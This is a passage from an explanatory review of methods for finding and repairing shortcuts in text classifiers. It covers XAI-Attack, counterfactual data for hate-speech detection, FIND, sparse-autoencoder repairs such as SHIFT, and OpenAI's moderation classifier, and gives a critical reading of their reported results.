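Training on rationales requires people to mark words in many texts. A classifier's own mistakes can also guide training. *XAI-Attack* (Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues, 2024) uses LIME to find the word most responsible for each mistake, inserts these words into other texts, and retrains the classifier on the texts that now fool it. Retraining on such adversarial examples with their correct labels is called adversarial training. The loss doesn't include attribution scores, so the classifier can't lower it just by changing how its explanations look.

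### One word from error to training example

Bayer and colleagues worked mainly with DistilBERT, and one of their tasks was SST2, a collection of film-review sentences. In one experiment they held out 10% of the training data, about 6,700 texts, to search for errors, and found the word "strain". The review sentences in the next few paragraphs are invented to show how each step treats this word.

The trained classifier labels the held-out texts. Suppose it labels "funny without any strain" negative, although the correct label is positive. When LIME is applied to this error, "strain" gets the highest score for the negative label, so the word becomes a candidate. LIME needs only the predicted labels for this, not the probabilities.

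Some candidates do indicate a label. "Enjoy" can mislead the classifier in a sentence like "Hard to say who might enjoy this", but it usually signals a positive review, so a classifier that learned to ignore it could get worse. To avoid this, an optional indicator filter runs LIME on the texts that the classifier labelled correctly. The filter keeps "strain" but drops any candidate that explains more than 1% of the correct decisions for a class.

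The software then puts "strain" in front of the held-out texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. "A warm and clever comedy" becomes "strain a warm and clever comedy". If the prediction flips to negative, the software adds the new text to the training data with its original label, positive. This happens with 1,511 positive texts. Finally, the researchers retrain DistilBERT on the original data plus all the new examples.

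Bayer and colleagues attribute the error to the training data, where "strain" occurred in 70 negative texts and 36 positive ones. That imbalance looks too small to explain so many flips. If the two classes are about equally large, it justifies roughly halving the odds of a positive label, which would flip only texts that the classifier had rated less than 66% likely to be positive. DistilBERT had probably also learned an unfavourable sense of "strain" from its earlier training on general text. Their list of supposedly neutral words also includes "pedestrian", which means dull in a film review.

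The repair could also create a new shortcut. All 1,511 added texts with "strain" are positive, so about 96% of the training texts containing the word are now positive. Adding the word to a similar number of negative texts would restore the balance, but the method keeps only texts whose prediction flips. Bayer and colleagues advise developers to review the new examples, which may introduce unwanted biases.

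They also tried a count filter, which drops a word if it flips more than 30% of the texts in a class. If half of the held-out texts are positive, "strain" flipped about 45% of the positive ones, so this filter would have removed their own best example.

### Results on Adversarial GLUE

Bayer and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built from GLUE, a widely used set of English language tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 kinds of attack, including misspellings, word substitutions, changed sentence structure and irrelevant additions, and included some examples written by people. For most of the automatic attacks, they kept an edited text only if three classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa misclassified it and at least four of five annotators still gave it the original label.

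They describe about 90% of the raw attacks as invalid or ambiguous, which overstates the problem, because between 60% and 80% of the examples were excluded for failing to fool all three classifiers or changing too many words. Of the rest, between 50% and 70% failed the annotators' checks, which fits the earlier evidence that word substitutions often damage the meaning.

The tasks are to decide whether a film-review sentence is positive (SST2), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one text follows from another (RTE and MNLI). MNLI has separate test sets for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. None of the tasks is hate speech detection.

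The table shows accuracy in percent. BAE and BERT-Attack, the substitution attacks described earlier, are used here to produce training examples. SMART instead adds small disturbances to the embeddings during training. The last column shows accuracy on all 738 test texts combined.

| Training | SST2 | RTE | QQP | QNLI | MNLI, familiar | MNLI, unfamiliar | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
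| No added examples | 32.4 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 59.5 | 36.4 | 29.0 | 43.0 |
| LIME, no filter | 45.9 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 65.5 | 57.9 | 38.3 | 57.3 |
| LIME, indicator filter | 45.3 | 64.2 | 73.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 43.8 | 55.7 |
| LIME, count filter | 38.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 48.8 |
| LIME, random position, no filter | 50.7 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 56.1 | 48.8 | 36.4 | 52.6 |
| SHAP, no filter | 39.2 | 46.9 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 37.2 | 30.9 | 42.0 |
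| BAE | 44.6 | 54.3 | 74.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 42.6 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 49.6 | 41.4 | 51.1 |
| SMART | 50.0 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 45.3 |

LIME without a filter gave the largest gains, 23 percentage points on QQP and 22 on RTE. The indicator filter also gave gains on every test set, though most were smaller. Replacing LIME with SHAP removed the benefit and lowered accuracy by 11 points on RTE and 9 on QNLI.

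Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Because the benchmark consists largely of texts that fooled similar networks, ordinary DistilBERT scores 32% on SST2, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier could rise from 32% to 46% just by making less predictable mistakes, but that can't explain scores near 80% on QQP and RTE.

### How much of the gain could be chance

The benchmark's public test sets are small. Hugging Face's *Adversarial GLUE* page lists 78 examples for QQP, so the rise from 55.1% to 78.2% means 61 correct answers instead of 43. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a gain from accuracy p₁ to accuracy p₂ on n texts is

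p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For QQP this gives 23 ± 14 points, so the data fit a true gain anywhere from 9 to 37 points. The same calculation for the other sets gives:

| Test set | Texts | Gain, no filter (points) | Gain, indicator filter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 148 | 13.5 ± 11.0 | 12.8 ± 11.0 |
| RTE | 81 | 22.2 ± 13.8 | 6.2 ± 15.0 |
| QQP | 78 | 23.1 ± 14.3 | 17.9 ± 14.8 |
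| QNLI | 148 | 6.1 ± 11.0 | 3.4 ± 11.1 |
| MNLI, familiar | 121 | 21.5 ± 12.3 | 22.3 ± 12.3 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar | 162 | 9.3 ± 10.2 | 14.8 ± 10.4 |

Each version has a gain clearly above zero on four of the six sets. The formula treats the two classifiers as if they had answered different texts, but they answered the same ones, so a better test would compare their answers text by text. Even in the least favourable case for QQP, where retraining corrected 35 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

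The comparison with other kinds of adversarial training is closer. Over all 738 texts, LIME beat BERT-Attack by 6.2 ± 5.1 points without a filter and by 4.6 ± 5.1 with the indicator filter. The unfiltered version was the best of five the researchers tried on this benchmark, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which texts are in the test set, not for variation between training runs. Bayer and colleagues don't report how many runs they did. All but one of their scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests single runs, since averaging over several runs would usually produce fractions. The test script on PEASEC's *XAI-Attack* code page also trains one classifier with the new examples and one without.

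### Test texts the classifier had already seen

A more serious problem is that all the classifiers had been trained on the unedited originals of many test texts, with the correct labels. Wang, Xu and colleagues made their automatic attacks by editing texts from GLUE's development sets, which are labelled texts set aside for tuning. Bayer and colleagues trained every classifier in the table above, including the one with no added examples, on those same development sets. The XAI-Attack versions were also trained on extra copies of many of these texts, each with a word added at the front, so they had more chances to memorise them.

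The RTE result looks particularly suspicious. Every RTE pair in the benchmark is an edited development pair. When Bayer and colleagues kept the development set out of training, DistilBERT scored only 58.8% on the unedited pairs, and 57.0% after adversarial training with the indicator filter. It is hard to see how a similar classifier could reach 80.2% on versions designed to be harder unless it recognised the pairs. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, a far larger model than DistilBERT, got 75.3% of the same 81 edited pairs right without being trained on the task.

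A fair test would find errors in held-out training data, as in the "strain" experiment, keep the development sets out of training, and then evaluate on Adversarial GLUE.

To find out what LIME contributes, the researchers could run another control that uses a random word from each misclassified text instead of the word LIME ranks first, keeping the other steps and the number of added examples the same. Any difference in results between the two versions would come from the explanation. They could measure the effect of repetition by adding copies of the same texts with a neutral word in front.

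The SHAP version comes closest to such a control. It followed the same steps with a different explanation method and did no better than training without added examples, so repeating development texts may not be enough to raise the scores. But SHAP may also have produced far fewer examples, and Bayer and colleagues do not report how many each version added. The comparisons with BAE and BERT-Attack are also inconclusive, because these methods differ from XAI-Attack in how they choose words and how they edit the text.

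### Labels, transfer and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training does harm if the added examples have wrong labels. Two annotators each labelled 100 original and 100 adversarial texts per task, without seeing a benchmark classifier's answer. On average across the six datasets, they agreed with the given label for 85% of the original texts and 81% of the adversarial ones. Agreement fell by more on SST2, QQP and QNLI, about 12 points each. In one bad example, putting "enjoy" in front of "but it could have been worse" turned a negative remark into a fairly positive one.

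Bayer and colleagues conclude that the examples rarely change the meaning. That is fair for RTE and MNLI but too generous for SST2, where annotators disagreed with a quarter of the adversarial labels. The annotation covered only examples made with the indicator filter. The unfiltered version, which had the highest scores, is also the most likely to contain words that change the true label.

The examples also fooled other networks trained on the same data. The table gives percent accuracy on examples made to fool one DistilBERT classifier.

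| Task | Another DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 19.4 | 34.2 | 61.8 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 68.8 | 42.9 |
| QQP | 33.0 | 47.7 | 76.5 |
| QNLI | 38.6 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| MNLI, familiar | 26.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar | 27.1 | 36.7 | 60.6 |

Much of the weakness therefore comes from something the networks share, such as their training data, rather than from chance in one training run. RoBERTa was the most robust on most tasks. A developer could use these words to test a new classifier before deciding whether to retrain it.

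Adversarial training with the indicator filter slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary GLUE texts, by 0.1 points on SST2, 1.8 on RTE and 1.1 on both QQP and QNLI. Bayer and colleagues argue that the old shortcuts raise scores on the ordinary tests, and point out that "strain" occurs in three negative SST2 test texts and no positive ones. Three texts can explain only a very small loss, but the loss on SST2 is only about one text out of 872.

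### Editing texts to change their labels

XAI-Attack adds a word that should not matter and keeps the label. To create counterfactually augmented data, people instead change a text just enough to change its correct label, and developers train on both versions. In one pair, an annotator made the sexist sentence "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". Since "sport" appears in both versions, it can't help the classifier tell them apart.

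In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) tested this on sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They replaced part of the original training data with edited texts, which kept the datasets the same size, so no gain could come from having more data. The table gives average F1 scores for BERT over five runs, first without and then with the edited texts.

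| Task | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

Scores fell on familiar texts and rose on unfamiliar ones, as expected if the classifiers were relying less on shortcuts. The gain for sexism detection was substantial, while the other two were small.

Training on the edited texts did not help detectors withstand attacks. Sen and colleagues concluded that it made no difference either way, but their hate-speech results suggest that it made detectors more vulnerable. When software replaced words with synonyms, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.85 for the detector trained on edited texts, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the ordinary one. Better performance on a new platform evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will withstand attacks.

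### More false positives on harmless mentions

Many of the edits change the words that name a group, as in the example with "Females". This teaches the classifier that such words matter, which Kennedy and colleagues had tried to prevent. In a simpler model whose word weights Sen and colleagues could read directly, training on edited texts made gender words rank higher for sexism, and slurs and other identity-based terms rank higher for hate speech.

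*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) measured the effects on HateCheck and on real posts that mention women, men or other groups. The table gives BERT's error rates when trained first without the edited texts and then with them.

| Detector and test | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
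| Sexism, real posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four tests, the new detectors caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless texts. On real posts, the sexism detector's false positive rate more than doubled. As with the penalty on group names, some of the extra recall may come just from flagging more posts.

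The hate-speech detector improved in both respects on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues found that it had learned to recognise friendly sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest this is because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, while 79% of the sexism edits changed gender words. Their tests with separate kinds of edit support this. On HateCheck, training only on edits to group or gender words produced the most false positives, and for hate speech a mixture of edits reduced them without lowering F1. Developers who commission such edits should therefore ask for several kinds, including harmless sentences that keep the group's name.

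### Edits written by language models

Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits from ChatGPT and two smaller language models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. They trained RoBERTa detectors on each kind and tested them on several datasets not used in training. For hate speech, human edits worked best and ChatGPT's worked nearly as well. For sexism, a mix of human and automatic edits worked best.

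The main problem was that the automatic edits often failed to change the label. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in a sentence claiming that men are more willing than women to take risks, which leaves it just as sexist. When two of the researchers checked 600 automatic edits, 57% of those for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech still had the original label. For ChatGPT, the figures were 14% and 42%. The detectors had trained on all of these texts as if the label had changed, so many of their training examples were mislabeled.

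Newer methods check or improve the edits before training. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model repeated feedback on its edits, which nearly doubled the share of edits that changed the label compared with asking once. *FitCF* (2025) uses LIME or integrated gradients to choose which words a language model should change, and more faithful attribution scores were associated with better edits. Explanations could therefore help produce counterfactual data as well as the label-preserving examples in XAI-Attack.

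Tests of such edits as training data have had mixed results:

- *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that checked edits raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, compared with 68.7% for unchecked edits. These pairs resemble the new training data, so some gain was to be expected.
- In *Macro* (2026), edits from a directly prompted language model lowered accuracy on two topic-classification datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%. Only edits from a model trained to produce better ones helped on both.
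- *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested classifiers on edits written by people. Training on automatic edits generally helped with topics but made classifiers less robust at judging whether one English sentence follows from another.

None of these three studies is about abuse. *Labels or Input?* (2025) is closer to that subject and reports higher F1 scores for detecting hateful memes after adding harmless versions of them, though memes combine text with images.

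Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, used language models for a different kind of edit, swapping one group's name for another while keeping the label. This worked about as well as swapping names from a dictionary, which needs less computation. The paper reports overall F1 scores of 0.61 for the language models and 0.79 for the dictionary, but the 0.61 matches a plain average over the four classes, and the same average for the dictionary is about 0.63.

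### Editing the text instead of retraining

A developer who uses someone else's language model may be unable to retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make the edits when a text arrives. A second model rewrites the text once for each value of a known shortcut, such as each religion, and the classifier's answers are combined in a weighted average:

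new prediction = sum over values s of: weight of s × f(text rewritten with s)

The invented sentence about baking bread has probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.71 for the three religions. Averaging these with equal weights gives every version 0.56. The detector then treats the groups alike, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags all three harmless sentences.

Matton and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, fixed weights rank texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. The probabilities may still be wrong, so a developer would need to choose a new threshold. They also propose estimating better weights from the language model's probabilities, and using equal weights when checks suggest the estimates are unreliable. On two text-classification benchmarks and six language models, this method often performed nearly as well as retraining on balanced data.

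Someone has to identify the shortcut before using the method, which assumes that changing the shortcut doesn't change the correct label. That assumption can fail for hate speech. In one pair from the 2021 study, an insult aimed at immigrants stopped being hate speech when an annotator redirected it at "my brother".

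## Switching off features inside a classifier

A developer with access to a network's internals can look for shortcuts there and disconnect them, whereas Matton and colleagues edited the incoming texts. A classifier's final layer uses a set of internal features, which are numbers that rise when a text contains certain patterns. If people can tell what a feature responds to, they can judge whether it is relevant to the task and switch it off if it isn't.

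### Word clouds for 30 features

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) tried this on convolutional networks with 30 features each. Each feature takes its value from the phrase of two, three or four words that matches it best. The researchers made a word cloud for each feature from the phrases it had picked out of the training texts, with stronger matches in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

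Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the class that each cloud fitted, or answered that it could be either. Ten workers judged each cloud. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature supported in the network, the researchers disabled the feature:

class probabilities = softmax( (W ⊙ Q) f + b )

Here f is the list of 30 feature values, W holds the final layer's weights, b is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Q starts as all ones, and disabling a feature sets its column to zeros, so the feature can no longer affect the output. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data, keeping all earlier layers fixed.

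The researchers first tested whether the workers' ratings identified useful features. They trained networks on only 500 Yelp reviews, so that some features would be poor, and sorted the features into three groups of ten by rating. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it slightly, to 0.743. The ratings were much less useful for recurrent networks, where disabling the ten best-rated features barely changed macro F1 (0.799 to 0.798) and disabling the middle ten lowered it more, to 0.785. The researchers suspect that their word clouds did not accurately show what recurrent features do.

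### Crowd workers and gender bias

The next experiment used two tasks in which gender is a known shortcut: telling surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and detecting abusive tweets. The workers had firm instructions not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. Another annotator then applied a stricter rule to the word clouds, disabling every feature whose main phrases contained a gender word.

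The table gives averages over three networks. Each gap is the sum of two absolute differences from the overall error rate, one for texts mentioning men and one for texts mentioning women.

| Task and judge | Features disabled, of 30 | Macro F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no repair | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
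| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Tweets, no repair | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Tweets, crowd workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Tweets, one annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

On the biographies, the crowd workers more than halved the false-negative gap, while F1 fell by less than two points. On the tweets, they made the false-positive gap worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse. The retrained final layer may have relied more heavily on them because it had fewer others to use, though the study did not test this.

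The stricter rule reversed the damage but lowered F1 by four points. The false-positive gap on the tweets fell by 0.027, which could be due to chance because there were only three networks and single networks varied by about 0.03. The gap's 0.071 increase with the crowd workers is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Removing names from the newsgroup classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and the web pages on which Ribeiro and colleagues had exposed the "Posting" shortcut. They removed the headers and footers before training, but their networks still learned to recognise atheism posts by names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Based on crowd workers' answers, they disabled an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. Disabling them lowered macro F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but raised it from 0.731 to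 0.799 on the web pages, with most of the gain in the atheism class.

This is good evidence that people other than the researchers can repair a shortcut. The workers only had to see that a word cloud full of first names fits neither religion nor atheism. They did not need to know what a shortcut is or notice that the network had one.

The method helped much less where the flaw was less obvious. In reviews of clothes, one feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews but don't explain why the reviews are positive. Disabling six such features raised macro F1 from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products.

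Larger networks pose two problems for this approach. With ten workers per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 judgements, while BERT, with 768 features before its final layer, would need 7,680. A single feature may also respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some harmful, so disabling it removes both.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes at some point inside (an activation) and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

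activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and each f records how strongly that feature is present, with nearly all of them at zero for any one token. In an invented example, the activation at the word "she" might be 2.1 times a direction for female pronouns plus 0.7 times a direction for medical biographies, plus a small error. Changing the 2.1 to zero removes the pronoun and leaves the rest in place. Training minimises

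loss = distance between the activation and its reconstruction + λ × sum of |fᵢ|

where the second term keeps the number of active features low. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on about two billion tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. The autoencoders still failed to capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect or remove a shortcut in that remainder.

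Machine-learning researchers also rated how interpretable the features and neurons (individual values inside the network) were, from 0 to 100. For a task with biographies, the most influential features averaged 81.5 and the most influential neurons 36.0. People without that background might find both harder to interpret.

### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The biographies task tested a repair called SHIFT. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels therefore fit gender as well as they fit profession. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the tokens of each biography.

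To repair the classifier, the researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much its loss would change if they set each feature to zero, and selected the 67 features with the largest effects. They then read texts that activated each one. One feature responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN", so they kept it. Another responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to write "husband" or "née", so they removed it. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional final step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

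They tested each version on biographies with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The middle column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50% for a classifier that ignores gender. All values are percentages.

| Version | Correct profession | Match with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
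| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed by hand, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The last row shows the ideal repair, which requires unbiased training data. SHIFT with retraining came very close to it. Retraining on biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the activations now contained little gender information for the linear layer to learn.

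Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could not tell what the neurons responded to. For the neuron row, they therefore chose neurons automatically using the balanced test biographies. SHIFT did not have this advantage, yet the neuron method still did much worse. But 55 neurons may be too few. In the same paper's work on grammar, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. A fairer comparison would also test removing several hundred neurons.

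The researchers later repeated the repair on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model. Removing 43 of 46 features by hand raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining then brought it to 95.0%, the same as the ideal repair. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect on either model, so the choice of features mattered.

The people who chose which features to switch off had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the flaw. SHIFT needs no gender labels and could in principle reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of, but this experiment did not test that. It also did not test the repaired classifier on texts edited to fool it.

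### A simpler repair for the same biographies

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that the test was too easy to show the value of sparse autoencoders. Ten of the 55 removed features came from the point just after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from preventing the classifier from using words like "she".

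A developer can do that without an autoencoder. The post deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the model's layer 1. This classifier scored 93.7%, with 89.2% on the worst group, which matches the best SHIFT result with much less effort.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SHIFT, because on layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion gave only 86.5%. A developer who had only the biased biographies could not have measured that layer 1 was better. Deletion also requires someone to know which words to delete. The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and suggests testing it on concepts that no list of words can capture, such as whether a text is deceptive.

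### Benchmarks for removing unwanted correlations

Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a small classifier trained to predict the unwanted signal, and scores the result as

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

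For the Pythia figures, the formula gives SHIFT without retraining a value of (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. It gives 0.76 for the ten early features alone and 0.44 for the 55 neurons.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures, including a score of this kind, to more than 200 autoencoders. For this score, the researchers removed a fixed number of features, from 5 to 500, without retraining the classifier. For most designs, the score for isolating gender fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The researchers suggest that large dictionaries split one concept into many narrow features, so removing a few leaves the rest in place. If so, a person using SHIFT would have more features to read and more chances to miss one. The exception was Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with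 size.

The benchmark turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. An autoencoder constructed from those features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The score tended to rise with an autoencoder's true quality when ten features were removed (a rank correlation of 0.65), but tended to fall when 500 were removed (−0.64). On a real model, the score went down during training for two of four autoencoders at the usual setting of ten features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark, though *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still uses it.

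These faults affect comparisons between autoencoders more than they affect SHIFT, because a developer with some unbiased test texts can measure a repaired classifier's accuracy directly. But the benchmark results give no reason to expect automatic repairs to work as well as the one done by hand. For one widely used autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured average scores of 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. These scores may be lower than SHIFT's 0.86 partly because SHIFT removed features from many layers and the benchmark removed them from only one.

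### Simple probes and single neurons

The evidence so far suggests that classifiers built on sparse features don't cope better with unfamiliar texts, though a developer might hope that using cleaner concepts would help. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared classifiers built on a few sparse features with plain logistic regression. The sparse features did worse when training data were scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test texts differed from the training texts. Researchers at Google DeepMind found much the same on a safety-related task that year, and announced in the title of their report that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of their benchmark's tasks.

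The main reason to use an autoencoder for debugging is that a person can read its features and remove some, but none of these comparisons included that step. Logistic regression on raw activations may be more accurate, but it does not produce a list of 67 items that a person can check.

Neurons could also supply such a list if people could interpret them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that small sets of ordinary neurons can account for a model's behaviour, contrary to what Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. If that holds for classifiers, developers could try SHIFT without first training autoencoders, which takes a lot of compute and leaves an unexplained error term.

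### Who does the debugging

FIND and SHIFT differ in who judged the features, which matters for any claim that explanations help people repair classifiers. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, seven recruited selected participants, three used crowd workers (FIND among them), four simulated the human feedback, and one did not report where its feedback came from. Simulated feedback can show that a repair works when someone gives the right answers, but not that real people would give those answers.

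There are also gaps in what people have tried to debug. Only two of the 15 studies used pre-trained language models such as BERT, and most of the older ones used simple models whose word weights people can read directly. Five used the newsgroup collection, whose shortcuts are unusually easy to see. Most of the studies showed people explanations of single predictions, which take a lot of work to go through. FIND gave an overview of the whole network and, according to the survey, worked better on serious flaws than on subtle ones.

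Tools that make such debugging convenient already exist. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) provides a web page where users see a classifier's word scores and click on words to raise or lower their importance, either in one text or wherever the word occurs. The software then retrains the classifier with explanation regularisation, which changes the weights rather than switching features off.

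The researchers tested XMD's effect on accuracy with simulated clicks instead of real users. They derived the clicks from existing rationales for film reviews and from a list of group identifiers for hate speech. On long film reviews from another source, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.5%. Much of this gain may be due to a starting accuracy that was low by chance, since Joshi and colleagues averaged 89.8% without feedback on the same data and kind of network. For hate speech, simulated clicks on correctly classified texts raised accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1% on one unfamiliar collection, but lowered it from 64.5% to 62.3% or 59.3% on another, depending on the penalty used.

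Lee and colleagues timed two graduate students, who each worked on 50 texts. The students took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and about 110 seconds when they marked the important words from scratch. The time saved is useful, but it does not show whether the students would have noticed a flaw, and people who start from a classifier's own highlights may accept some that they would not have chosen.

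Who should give feedback also depends on the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that developers rarely know enough medicine to judge a classifier of medical records and may need to ask doctors. For some tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, ordinary readers do poorly, so a majority vote of crowd workers would be a poor way to choose which features to remove.

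## Repairs to moderation and security filters in service

Most of the classifiers described so far existed only for research. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI debugged the classifier behind its Moderation endpoint, which outside developers could use. This classifier was a small GPT model that scored texts for eight kinds of undesired content, including hate, violence and self-harm. The researchers used a method related to occlusion to look for phrases that had too much influence on its scores, and they added several kinds of training data. The classifier got much better at finding hate in texts from OpenAI's own services, but most of the measured gain came from newly labelled data.

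### Deleting tokens until the score falls

The method, input reduction, starts with a training text that the classifier flags. It deletes the token that matters least to the score, then the next, and stops when the score drops below 0.8. The last few tokens that kept the score up are the key tokens. In this invented example, they are "all immigrants":

| Text left | Score for hate |
|---|---|
| Yesterday all immigrants in the queue got a free lunch | 0.94 |
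| all immigrants in the queue got lunch | 0.93 |
| all immigrants got lunch | 0.91 |
| all immigrants | 0.88 |
| immigrants | 0.55 |

Unlike occlusion, input reduction shows how little text is enough to produce the label. OpenAI's models sometimes labeled "all immigrants." hateful. Of the 21 training texts that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and 4 were harmless, including a warning that people who make such threats go to jail.

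Input reduction cut the average training text from 722.3 characters to 15.9, or about two or three words. Markov and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the key tokens were signs of undesired content. They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found three faults. Irrelevant symbols such as full stops raised the score, some reduced texts were so long that the classifier had probably memorised the text, and the classifier handled misspellings badly. They had only partly fixed these faults when they published.

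The 97% figure may be too favourable. It comes from comparing the key tokens with keyword lists and third-party moderation services, and Hartmann and colleagues later found that such services often rely on words like "black" themselves. If OpenAI's classifier shared a shortcut with those services, the comparison would have counted that shortcut as a good reason. Two-word fragments are unlike most texts that a moderation service receives, so a false alarm on "all immigrants." is a reason to test full sentences containing the phrase, but it doesn't prove that the classifier misclassifies them.

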